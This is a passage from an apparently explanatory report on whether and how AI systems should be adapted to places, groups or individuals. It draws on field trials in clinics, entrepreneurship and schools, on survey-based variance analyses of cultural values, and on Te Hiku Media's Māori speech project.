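If a system works in one place and fails in another, it doesn't follow that adapting it would fix the problem. To find out, researchers would have to compare adapted and unadapted versions in the same place. For example, they could randomly assign the clinics in two towns to have no AI, a general AI assistant, or the same assistant adapted to local guidelines, and then count the correct diagnoses per 100 patients.

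| | No AI | General assistant | Adapted assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 60 | 70 | 71 |
| Second town | 60 | 61 | 70 |

In the first town, the general assistant adds 10 correct diagnoses and adaptation adds one more. In the second, the general assistant adds almost none and adaptation adds nine. If the researchers had left out the middle column, which shows the general assistant's results, they would have found a gain of about 10 in both towns and might have credited both gains to local adaptation. Most of the real trials discussed here did not test a general assistant separately.

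### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but doctors can often prevent blindness if they catch the damage early. Google developed a deep-learning system, which is software that learns patterns from many examples, to detect the damage in photographs of the back of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared such a system with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, all of which were "gradable", or clear enough to assess.

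For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. The research built on a partnership with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. They found that social and physical conditions in the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. Nurses had been assessing each eye photograph themselves before sending it to a specialist, and their ability to do so varied, so the system could be most useful to the least confident nurses. But a nurse who has to take the photograph in a bright, crowded room may get one that no system can grade, and the patient may then have to travel to a specialist even if their eyes are healthy.

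Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues' larger study of the system in use, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients and found that the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. The study referred 2,412 patients, almost a third, because of eye disease, poor sight or an ungradable photograph. These results are compatible with what the nurses reported, because a system can assess most eyes correctly and still send many people on unnecessary journeys.

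Neither study tested local adaptation. Beede and colleagues showed why a clinic's conditions matter, but had no comparison group of clinics where conditions had been improved. The accuracy study ran from December 2018 to March 2020, ending shortly before Beede and colleagues published their paper. The accuracy study's good results are therefore not evidence that developers read about the problems and fixed them.

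### A safety net for Kenyan clinicians

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. While the officer types up a visit, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. If the model finds no problem, the officer sees a green tick. A yellow bell marks optional advice, and a red pop-up shows a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer still makes every decision.

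Penda adapted the tool without retraining the model. It changed the model's instructions, which included a summary of clinical guidelines, and the way the tool fitted into a visit. Staff revised the instructions after the tool recommended tests that the clinics did not have. They also made the red warnings less sensitive to gaps in a patient's history, because avoiding these warnings would have required officers to change their note-taking too drastically.

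Timing was a problem too. Officers had to click a button to use an earlier version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered checking the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The final version runs whenever the officer moves on from an important section of the notes, and responds in under three seconds on average.

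Early in 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Outside doctors rated the notes from a sample of these visits without knowing who had used the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

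One part of the study comes close to testing how much implementation mattered. In the first month, when clinicians had the tool but little encouragement to use it, treatment errors were only 4% lower. The 13% reduction came in the following weeks, after Penda had made the tool faster and begun coaching clinicians who ignored its warnings. Korom and colleagues see this as evidence that active support matters. They may be right, but the clinicians had also had more practice by then, and both estimates are imprecise. The tool's effect on the choice of diagnostic tests was, if anything, slightly larger in the first month.

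In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics for 14 days to see whether their treatment failed. They counted treatment as failed if, for example, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or turned out to have a condition that the officer had missed. This happened to 2.2% of the patients whose officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, failure was estimated to be less likely with the tool, but not by enough to rule out chance.

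The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. A panel of Kenyan doctors who reviewed 2,000 of the visits did find that officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan.

Better decisions may take longer than two weeks to affect patients' health. Michigan Public (2026) described a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, "something I would have missed on any other day". She credited AI Consult, and a specialist confirmed that the child had a heart defect. If she had missed it, the child might have had no symptoms for the next 14 days, and the trial would have counted the visit as a success. Officers also didn't always take the advice.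 In a review of 1,000 red warnings, the panel considered 92% of them safe and appropriate or mostly so, but officers fully followed only about 20% of them and disregarded 23%.

Clinicians' decisions improved with a locally adapted tool, but neither study tested whether the adaptation helped, because the comparison group had no AI. Penda's experience makes it likely that timing mattered, since officers can hardly use advice that arrives after the patient has left. Nobody knows how much the Kenyan guidelines added, but Penda could find out by giving some officers the same tool without the guidelines in its instructions.

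### Business advice that helped some and hurt others

Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs in 2023 for *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They gave a random half access to a WhatsApp business adviser powered by OpenAI's GPT-4. The others received links to ordinary business guides, which they apparently didn't use. The researchers asked everyone about their revenue and profits three times before the adviser became available and four times afterwards.

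The adviser had no detectable effect on average. But entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing worse than the median did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those above the median may have gained more than 15%. The evidence is stronger for the loss than for the gain.

The weaker and stronger entrepreneurs asked similar questions and received similar advice, so the researchers think the difference came from which suggestions the entrepreneurs put into practice. The adviser typically offered three to five ideas of varying quality at a time. In an example from Otis and colleagues, an entrepreneur with good judgement can ignore a poor idea, cutting prices, and pick a good one, renting out new gaming accessories. In their MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers also identify judgement as the key factor.

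One of the weaker entrepreneurs sold milk and had lost customers after raising prices. The seller asked what else to stock and chose other dairy products, including yogurt, from the adviser's list. The seller later reported that there was no reliable supplier and that customers didn't like the new products. The adviser responded with more general suggestions, such as looking in online directories and attending trade shows. Someone who knew the local market might have warned the seller before they spent money on the new products.

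The researchers had adapted the adviser to Kenya. They spent several months writing its instructions and asked Kenyan entrepreneurs whether its answers were clear, relevant and practical. The instructions told it to use simple English, ask about the location and type of business, and avoid expensive or high-tech solutions. Everyone with access got this version, including the people who lost money, so adapting it to the country didn't prevent their losses. But nobody used an unadapted version, so the experiment couldn't show whether the adaptation helped. The weaker entrepreneurs might have lost even more with ordinary GPT-4.

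The researchers recruited participants through advertisements on Meta's platforms, and just over half had completed college. The "weaker" group in this study therefore wasn't necessarily poor or uneducated by Kenyan standards, and older traders with less schooling might respond differently.

### Tutors in two school systems

In 2026, researchers published results from two large trials of AI maths tutors. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) covers 12 schools in Sierra Leone, and *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covers 18 in Tennessee. The average gain was much larger in Sierra Leone, but the two trials had little in common.

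| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini app | Khan Academy exercises with a chatbot tutor, Khanmigo |
| Pupils | Ordinary maths classes in grades 7 and 8 | Pupils in grades 6 to 8 who needed remedial maths |
| Use of the AI | Teachers planned lessons around it and pupils worked in pairs | Pupils practised at their own level and could ask it for help |
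| Comparison group | Usual lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other maths software |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years |
| Average gain in standard deviations | 0.26 | 0.06 to 0.08 per school year |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The gain may have been larger in Sierra Leone because qualified teachers are scarce there, but the difference could equally have come from the tool, the lesson plans or the type of pupil. The Sierra Leonean estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49.

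The gap between grades in Sierra Leone was more than twice as large as the gap between the two countries' averages. Pupils in grade 8 gained about 0.35 standard deviations, while those in grade 7 ended up about 0.08 behind classmates who had ordinary lessons. Only 16 grade 7 classes took part, so a few unusual classes could have distorted the result. Still, testing the tutor in just one of these grades would have been misleading about the other.

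Pupils who started stronger gained more. By the trial's estimates, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one the same distance below average gained about 0.06. This resembles the pattern among the Kenyan entrepreneurs, except that weaker pupils didn't generally lose out. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026), written by Ghahramani for Google DeepMind, acknowledges this gap and announces plans for trials in other countries.

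In Tennessee, almost all pupils tried the chatbot, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resembled those that other researchers had found for Khan Academy without AI, so the exercises may explain most of the gains.

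Neither trial tested local adaptation. The Sierra Leonean pupils used the standard Gemini app, but their teachers wrote the opening prompts for each lesson and had learned in training how to mention the pupils' grade and country. Each school also had a monitor who charged the devices and helped with technical problems. The trial compared this whole package with ordinary lessons, and the same app might have achieved very little without someone to keep the tablets charged.

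An experiment in India came closer to separating the effect of a tool from the effect of the help around it. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, all of which had access to Khan Academy. They tested whether more support for organising its use would get pupils to practise more and learn more, and their title reports "massive learning gains". This is evidence that schools need help to fit software into their routines, but not that the software itself should change, for example by adding Indian examples to the exercises.

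### General systems that work without local versions

A general system can do well in a place its developers did not specifically have in mind. Pupils in Sierra Leone learned from the same app that anyone can use, and Google replaced the underlying model with a newer one partway through the trial. Penda built its tool so it could switch to another company's general model without retraining. Agweyu and colleagues cite studies in which general models matched or outperformed clinicians on some written medical cases. Written cases are easier than real visits because someone has already collected the relevant facts, but the results suggest that much medical knowledge applies in more than one country.

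Some failures call for a better general design rather than a local one. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment in which secondary school pupils had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while practising maths. They solved more practice problems but did worse in exams taken without it. Pupils who used a version restricted to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm. The change that helped had nothing to do with the pupils' region or culture. Pupils who copy answers from a chatbot probably learn as little in Freetown as in Chattanooga, and a tutor that makes them do the work could help in both places.

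## Should AI be fitted to a region, a group or a person?

A developer who accepts that people differ still has to decide which differences to design for. Country is the obvious starting point because laws, languages and survey results are already sorted by country. But designing for the average person in each country still assumes uniformity, though within countries instead of across all of humanity. A chatbot that gives every Nigerian the advice an average Nigerian would approve of treats all Nigerians as typical of their country, which is essentialism about groups.

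Essentialism can leave a user worse off than ignoring their culture would. The April audit included an anxious user whose family was ashamed of therapy. A chatbot with no information about the user's country would probably say to follow the doctor's advice. One tuned to average Nigerian opinion might suggest sparing the family's feelings, and a Nigerian user could go without treatment because the developer had tried to respect their culture.

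### One label for half the world

People who criticise AI ethics for ignoring most of the world often call the neglected part the "Global South". The term usually covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, most of Asia, and the Pacific islands. In *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 AI ethics scholars and practitioners about the term and identified four stereotypes it tends to carry: that these countries are all alike, that they lag behind in developing and regulating AI, that their people don't understand technology, and that they are mainly a market for other countries' products.

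The interviewees' examples show how the label could mislead a designer. A Nigerian researcher living in Namibia said that smartphones and public wifi were almost everywhere in Namibia, while Nigerians went online with whatever device they had. An app designed for "African users" with new phones would suit Namibia much better than Nigeria. An Ethiopian researcher recalled a panel where the moderator kept asking about AI regulation in Africa, as if more than 50 countries had a common policy. The label also hides differences within countries. A Black Brazilian participant thought that lower-caste Indians were often closer in experience to Black Brazilians than either group was to the white elite of São Paulo.

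Of the 20 interviewees, 18 had used the term in their own published material. Several said they felt pressure to use it because reviewers and funders in rich countries expected it. One Latin American researcher said she had to explain why work on her country mattered elsewhere, while Americans could study the United States without naming the country. The interviewees all spoke English and most had doctorates, so the study can't show how common these stereotypes are among the engineers who build AI systems.

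*Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (2025), a brief on the same research from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, recommends grounding AI policy in specific regions, countries and communities, and in the power structures that matter there, rather than looking for a better label. That is an improvement, but countries and communities are groups too. The Nigerian researcher's comparison was a generalisation about more than 200 million people. Whether such generalisations are good enough to design with depends on how much people in the same country differ.

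### Splitting the variance

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much people differ. Statisticians can split it into variance between groups and variance within them. In this invented example, four people in each of two countries rate from 1 to 10 how much weight an AI adviser should give their family's wishes.

| | Ratings | Average | Variance within the country |
|---|---|---|---|
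| Country A | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Country B | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 7 | 5 |

The average of all eight ratings is 6 and their variance is also 6. Each country's average is 1 away from the overall average, so the variance between the countries is 1. The variance within them is 5, and the two parts add up to the total:

total variance (6) = variance between countries (1) + average variance within countries (5)

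Country therefore explains about 17% of the variance. People in Country B care more about their families' wishes on average. But the person in Country A who answered 8 cares more than half the people in Country B do, and a chatbot that adapted to national averages would underestimate how much that person cares.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined three sets of survey data: one from students and teachers in 67 countries, and representative samples from 19 European countries and from 62 countries worldwide. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that strong claims about culture determining values are false. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence as highly important. Only conformity values seemed suitable for measuring culture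 as a system of shared meanings.

In *On “Nationology”* (2021), Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues defend nations as cultural units. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so it makes little sense to look for it in the differences between individuals. Averaging people's answers removes random variation and leaves the nation's central tendency, which they compare to a gravitational pull on individuals. When they averaged World Values Survey answers by town or region, they found that nations captured most of the variation in cultural values.

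Both findings can be true of the same people. Suppose Countries A and B each have many towns of 100 residents, drawn at random from the country's population. Chance differences mostly cancel out in a town's average, so the variance within a country falls from 5 between people to 5/100, or 0.05, between town averages. The variance between the countries stays at 1, so country explains 1/1.05, or about 95%, of the variance between towns, but only 17% of the variance between people. Real towns aren't random samples, so the effect would be weaker in practice.

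A government forecasting how two countries will vote on a treaty needs averages, and for that purpose Akaliyski and colleagues have a good case. But a chatbot talks to one person at a time, so the variance between individuals matters more to its developer. Replacing countries with smaller groups may not help, because in the same paper ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, and categories such as age or class, explained almost nothing beyond what nations already explained.

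How much country matters also depends on the subject. In *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) calculated how much of the variance in answers to 243 survey questions was between countries. The share averaged 31% for questions about sexuality and 26% for religion, but only 9% for views on science and technology. The importance of family hardly varied between countries. Country did not explain more than half of the variance for any question. National differences are therefore much larger for a sex education chatbot than for a physics tutor. Relying on national averages is also riskier in sex education, because a teenager whose views differ from her neighbours' may have nobody else to ask.

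Some facts barely vary within a country. Everyone in Kenya is subject to Kenyan law, and a doctor in Nairobi can prescribe only the drugs available there. A developer can adapt a system to a place's laws, currency, drug supplies or growing seasons without assuming anything about its residents' values. Much of the adaptation at the Penda clinics was of this kind.

### Countries against fifteen characteristics

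Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared country with finer groups. They took 50,116 people's answers to 47 questions about values and opinions, from a survey of 29 European countries and Israel. They then put each question 20 times to ten language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. To score a person's alignment with a model on a question, they took the distance between the person's answer and the model's most common answer, divided it by the number of possible answers and subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 4 on a five-point scale and the model most often answers 2, the score for that question is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. Each person's overall alignment score with a model is the average across the questions that all ten models answered.

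The models' answers were closer to those of richer, better-educated and less religious people, and to those of people in Scandinavia and central Europe. Sweden had the highest average score, 0.09 above Bulgaria, which had the lowest. Protestants scored about 0.05 higher than Muslims and Orthodox Christians, and people who felt most comfortable with their household income scored 0.04 higher than those who felt least comfortable. Comparing these gaps somewhat overstates the importance of country, because the highest and lowest of 30 countries will tend to be further apart than the highest and lowest of a few income categories.

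The shares of variance are a fairer comparison. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variance in people's scores, depending on the model. That was about as much as, or more than, 15 social characteristics explained together, including education, income, occupation, religion, age and gender. Country and these characteristics combined explained 28% to 43%. Wightman and colleagues also reweighted the samples to give every country roughly the same social mix, and the differences between countries hardly shrank. The number of Bulgarians who are poor or Orthodox therefore doesn't fully explain Bulgaria's low score.

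But country explained much less for most models, both in absolute terms and relative to the social characteristics, when the researchers used only 21 questions about personal values, such as how important it is to be rich or to think up new ideas. The full set also includes questions about climate change, the European Union and gay rights, and answers to those may reflect a country's politics and media. A developer deciding whether to adapt by country therefore needs to know which kind of question the product will deal with.

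The scores measure how close people are to a model, not how close they are to each other. If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, a person who answers 1 and a person who answers 5 both score 0.6, although they completely disagree. The 28% therefore doesn't estimate how much people's countries explain their values. Still, the study conflicts somewhat with the claim that social categories add almost nothing to what nations explain. This may be partly because Wightman and colleagues analysed individuals, whereas Akaliyski and colleagues emphasised averages.

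People also differ widely within countries outside Europe. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. The study accompanies Community Alignment, a public dataset of people's choices between AI answers. Participants read everyday requests to a chatbot and chose between four answers, three of which expressed different values, such as a religious, a secular and a balanced reply. In every country, the average preference was near the balanced answer, but many people clearly preferred secular answers and many others traditional ones. The same was true of the choice between self-expression and security.

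Some of this spread is probably noise. Each participant saw 20 requests, and about seven would have concerned each of these two contrasts, so even people with no preference would often have landed on one side by chance. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 language models in English, almost all the answers were secular and focused on self-expression. Only 41% of the participants had preferences within the range that the models covered. If a developer made the Indian version of a chatbot traditional and kept the American version secular, it would still not suit a large share of people in each country.

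### Guessing a country from forty answers

Although people within a country differ a lot, a computer can often predict which country someone comes from, because many small differences between countries add up. In the PLURAL dataset, for example, a model predicted people's country with 89.4% accuracy.

If two countries of equal size differ by 0.3 within-country standard deviations in their average answer to a question, and the answers in each follow a bell curve, the two countries' answers overlap by 88% and country explains only about 2% of the variance. A gap of this size is realistic. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, compared 60 countries in pairs and found that their average trust in science differed by 0.31 standard deviations.

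The best way to guess someone's country from one answer is to pick the country with the closer average. The dividing line lies 0.15 standard deviations from each average, so the guess is right about 56% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Now suppose there are 40 such questions, with answers that are independent of each other within each country. Averaging a person's 40 answers leaves the gap between the countries at 0.3, but shrinks the spread between people by a factor of √40, to about 0.16. For *n* questions, the share of correct guesses is:

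accuracy = Φ(0.15 × √*n*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its mean. The accuracy is 56% for one question, 68% for ten and 83% for 40. Real answers are rarely independent. For example, someone who opposes divorce is also more likely to oppose abortion. If every pair of answers had a correlation of just 0.1, 40 questions would give an accuracy of only 67%. But some questions separate countries by much more than 0.3 standard deviations, which would raise the accuracy.

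If a developer knows a user's country and guesses that she falls on its side of the dividing line on one particular matter, the guess will be right 56% of the time. The 83% doesn't help with that guess, so being able to predict people's countries accurately is weak evidence that developers should adapt answers by country.

The way researchers present differences can also encourage essentialism. Hanel and colleagues point out that Yemenis trust science more than Americans by half a standard deviation, but the two distributions overlap by 80%. In further experiments, readers who saw only bar charts of group averages with a shortened axis greatly underestimated how similar the groups were. A cultural map that shows each country as a single dot probably has a similar effect.

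Sorting people by politics doesn't produce uniform groups either. Hanel, Zarzeczna and Haddock (2019), in *Sharing the Same Political Ideology Yet Endorsing Different Values*, studied supporters of the left, right and centre in 20 European countries and Israel. Personal values varied more within the far left and within the far right than among moderates. Country explained, on average, 11% of the variance in values on the far left and 8% in the other two groups.

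### Fitting the individual

One argument for adapting AI to individuals is that even a well-defined group may have no typical member. In a 1952 report, *The "Average Man"?*, Gilbert Daniels, a lieutenant at a US Air Force medical laboratory, examined the body measurements of 4,063 Air Force personnel. None was average on all ten of the measurements he considered, according to *A contemporary investigation into anthropometric dimensions and applications for design* (Pettys-Baker et al., 2022).

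A rough calculation shows why. Suppose "average" means being in the middle 30% of the group on a given measurement. If the ten measurements were unrelated, the chance of being average on all of them would be 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, so we would expect 0.02 such people among 4,063. Body measurements are related, since tall people tend to have long arms, but evidently not closely enough for any of these men to be average on all ten. People's needs and values also vary in many ways. A user might be typical of her country in her religion, income, schooling and views on marriage, but the more such traits a developer considers, the less likely anyone is to be typical in all of them.

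Jutta Treviranus, who founded the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, makes a related case from the experience of disabled people. She argues for "one-size-fits-one" design, in which a system adjusts to each person and its designers include people whom standard products fail. Disabled people share little except that designers have overlooked them, so there is no average disabled user to design for. A blind person may need text read aloud, which is useless to a deaf person, and somebody who is deaf and blind may need braille.

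Treviranus has described testing software meant to guide driverless cars through junctions. When she tested it with a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet, the software would have driven the car into her. The developers said it needed more data about people in wheelchairs. After they trained it on such data, it made the same mistake with greater confidence, presumably because it had learned that wheelchairs usually move the other way. This is one anecdote about early systems, but it shows how adapting to a group can endanger an unusual member of it.

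These arguments support designs that people can adjust, not necessarily a separate design for each person. A seat that slides and tilts can fit thousands of pilots without anyone measuring them. Similarly, a chatbot could let users choose between short and detailed answers, or say whether they want religious considerations included, so the developer would not have to guess their preferences from their nationality. But these controls help only people who can find and understand them, and some people need help setting them up.

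One setting per person may not be enough either. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (2025), Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez argue that fixed value profiles are poor guides because people's values depend on what they are using AI for. A woman might want her family's views to count when she plans a wedding but not when she asks about contraception. In a small experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4o to respond as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India. Its answers were slightly closer to those of real people when it reasoned before choosing an option, but the difference was within the margin of error for three of the countries and only just exceeded it for China. When GPT-4o wrote articles, speeches or social media posts on the same questions, between 29% and 40% of them took no clear position. A profile based on multiple-choice answers may therefore be a poor guide to how a system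 behaves in actual use.

### What a closer fit costs

Fitting AI to smaller groups requires more data. If each of the 15 characteristics that Wightman and colleagues studied had only three categories, there would be 3¹⁵, or more than 14 million, combinations. Even a survey of 50,116 people would include nobody from most of them. But a developer may not need data on every combination. Allowing the characteristics to interact with each other and with country hardly improved the researchers' predictions, which suggests that the effect of schooling, for instance, is much the same across Europe. However, a developer who relied on these average effects would overlook a small group with unusual needs.

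Individual adaptation has a different statistical problem because one person provides very little data. In the example of Countries A and B, a developer who gives every user the overall average setting will have an average squared error of 6, which is the total variance. Using each country's average reduces the error to 5. The developer could ask each user instead, but people's answers change with their mood and the wording of the question. Suppose this adds random error with a variance of 10 to each answer.

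| What the developer relies on | Squared error after 1 answer | After 2 answers | After 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both countries | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average of the user's country | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The user's answers alone | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| The country's average and the user's answers combined | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

After one answer, a developer who relied on it completely would do worse than one who applied the same setting to everybody. The best method is to start from the country's average and move towards the user's answers as they accumulate. With one answer, the country's average gets a weight of two-thirds and the answer one-third, because the answer is twice as unreliable. After ten answers, the country's average hardly affects the estimate. A developer who had started from the average of both countries would have an error of 0.86 instead of 0.83.

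Given these numbers, a person's country is a reasonable basis for a first guess about what she wants, but a poor reason to overrule her once she has stated a preference. The calculation assumes that the developer knows the country's average exactly, which is least realistic for small minorities. It also covers only preferences, so ten answers from a diabetic man about how much sugar he would like in his cake would not establish how much he can safely eat.

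Errors in individual settings are also harder to detect. Penda could compare thousands of visits with and without its tool, but if every clinical officer had a different version, each version would have too few patients for a reliable comparison. Testing the method that produces the settings could still show whether personalisation works on average, but not whether it has gone wrong for a particular user.

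Personalisation puts privacy at risk because small clues add up, as they do in guesses about nationality. Forty answers that each reveal almost nothing could together indicate someone's religion or sexuality as well as their country. A user who has told a chatbot only about music, food and weekend plans may have given it enough to guess that he is gay. In a country that punishes homosexuality, such a profile is dangerous if the police obtain it. Developers can reduce the risk by storing preferences on the user's own device, or by relying on settings that users choose rather than traits that software infers. Adapting AI to a place's laws and growing seasons requires much less personal information. Close personalisation can also encourage flattery and leave people with few facts in common.

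### Decisions that people share

Some decisions can't have a different answer for each person. Nadia and Tomas can water their crops on different schedules, but they share one river, which has 100 units of water to divide between them. Suppose Nadia's AI adviser adopts her view that the farmer with the driest soil should get the most, and allots her 70 units. Tomas's adopts his view that everyone should get an equal share, and allots him 50. Each adviser has fitted its user, but together they have allotted 20 more units than the river has.

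The water rule should be fitted to everyone who depends on the river. They may live in two countries and speak three languages, while most of their compatriots never use the river, so fitting the rule to a national culture would make little more sense than fitting it to Nadia. The same holds for air pollution, traffic lights and the moderation of a public forum, where one person's setting changes what other people experience.

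In public services, separate answers for different people are often possible but unfair. Suppose two widows with the same income and rent apply for housing benefit, and an AI system has learned that one complains when she is dissatisfied and the other accepts whatever she gets. A system personalised for user satisfaction could pay the first one more and leave both content, but the women are entitled to the same amount. They also need a common rule to discover and challenge mistakes. If the system decided each case by a different standard, the quieter widow could not cite the other's payment as evidence that her own was too low.

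A common rule can take account of individual circumstances. It might, for example, give extra money to everyone who needs space for a wheelchair. The office can also explain its decision in the applicant's language, or send someone to her home if she can't travel. An AI system could do much of that work for each applicant, but it should not decide the rule separately for each one.

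## What does it take to design an AI system for one local situation?

Once a developer has chosen the people a system is for, such as the farmers on one river or the patients of one clinic, adapting the system to them takes eight steps. Teams often have to repeat some of these steps.

| Step | Who does it | What it produces | How it commonly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the problem needs AI | The people who have the problem, with an adviser who doesn't sell AI | A description of the problem and the alternatives | The team starts with a tool and looks for a use |
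| Find who is affected | Designers and local people | A list of groups and their conflicting interests | The list includes only users |
| Turn values into requirements | Local experts and engineers | Tests with a pass mark | The team keeps whatever is easy to count |
| Obtain data | An organisation that contributors trust | Data, and a record of what people agreed to | People agree to one use and the developer adds another |
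| Test | Local users and specialists | Results for each group and a decision to release or wait | A good average hides a failure |
| Deploy | Local staff with paid time for it | A working service and someone to call for help | Support ends with the pilot |
| Monitor | The operator and an outside checker | Regular error rates for each group | Small groups supply too little data |
| Let people contest, change or stop the system | A body independent of the developer | Corrections, and sometimes a shutdown | Complaints reach someone who can't act on them |

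Te Hiku Media, a radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, went through most of these steps when it taught computers to transcribe te reo Māori, the Māori language. Five local tribes own the station. Its staff have written frankly about what went wrong.

### Does the problem need AI?

Te Hiku began other digital work before it turned to AI. Its article *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022) describes a meeting in May 2013 at which elders and other native speakers steered the station towards digital innovation. They wanted the station to spread the Māori of their own homelands, which differs from the standard version in textbooks. Staff digitised the station's archive and later began publishing interviews with elders alongside transcripts, so that learners could look up unfamiliar phrases. Transcribing was slow, and few people knew the language well enough to do it, according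 to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022).

The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* puts the archive at around 1,000 hours of Māori speakers, while ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, mentions 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio. If each hour takes eight hours to transcribe, one person would need between five and 16 years to transcribe it all. Fluent speakers were scarce, and those who spent their days typing had less time to teach. If software produced a rough transcript, they would only have to correct it. That was a better reason to use AI than saving money, because at NZ$50 an hour the transcription would cost between NZ$400,000 and NZ$1.4 million, much less than the station later received for language technology.

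Many teams don't compare their AI system with solutions that don't need AI. In California, a bus driver's son kept missing his HIV clinic appointments because they fell during his father's working hours. A hospital could train a model to predict which patients will miss appointments, and it would probably have flagged this case. But the family needed an appointment outside the father's working hours, which a hospital can offer without AI.

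### Finding who is affected

Value sensitive design, which the American researcher Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing in the 1990s, is a method for considering people's values from the start of the design process. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, note that it covers both the people who use a system (direct stakeholders) and those who don't use it but are affected by it (indirect stakeholders). Designers carry out three kinds of investigation. They work out whom the system affects and which values are at stake (conceptual), interview and observe those people (empirical), and examine how a particular mechanism would support or hinder the values they have found (technical).

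Te Hiku worked from Māori custom rather than this method, but its project illustrates what each investigation might find. Learners and station staff are direct stakeholders. The indirect ones include the elders on the recordings, their descendants, and speakers of other dialects, who may find that learners treat the software's version as the correct one. A conceptual investigation would reveal a conflict between protecting knowledge and sharing it. Indigenous communities often keep knowledge private because outsiders have exploited it, but Te Hiku notes in its article that this can also keep it from their own people. The conflict was serious here because 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the far north.

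In an empirical investigation, designers would ask families which recordings distant relatives may hear, and in a technical one they would compare places to store the recordings. Posting the recordings on Facebook or YouTube would have made them easy to find, but Te Hiku's leaders did not want to give those companies rights over the data, so the station built its own platform.

In value sensitive design, designers may interview everyone affected, write down their values and then make the decisions alone. Participatory design gives those people a share in the decisions. It began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions and researchers worked together on the computer systems that employers were bringing into workplaces. Participants might sketch a screen, try out a paper mock-up or reject a feature. Te Hiku goes further, because the community owns the organisation that employs the engineers.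 Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that nine of the 11 people on Te Hiku's data science project were Indigenous.

### Unpaid, symbolic or captured

Critics object that participation is often a way to get free labour, or approval for decisions already made. The American planner Sherry Arnstein made the second complaint in 1969, when she ranked kinds of citizen participation on a ladder from manipulation to citizen control. She counted consultation as tokenism if officials could ask for opinions and then ignore them. Local elites can also take over the process by attending the meetings, speaking for everybody and steering the benefits towards themselves.

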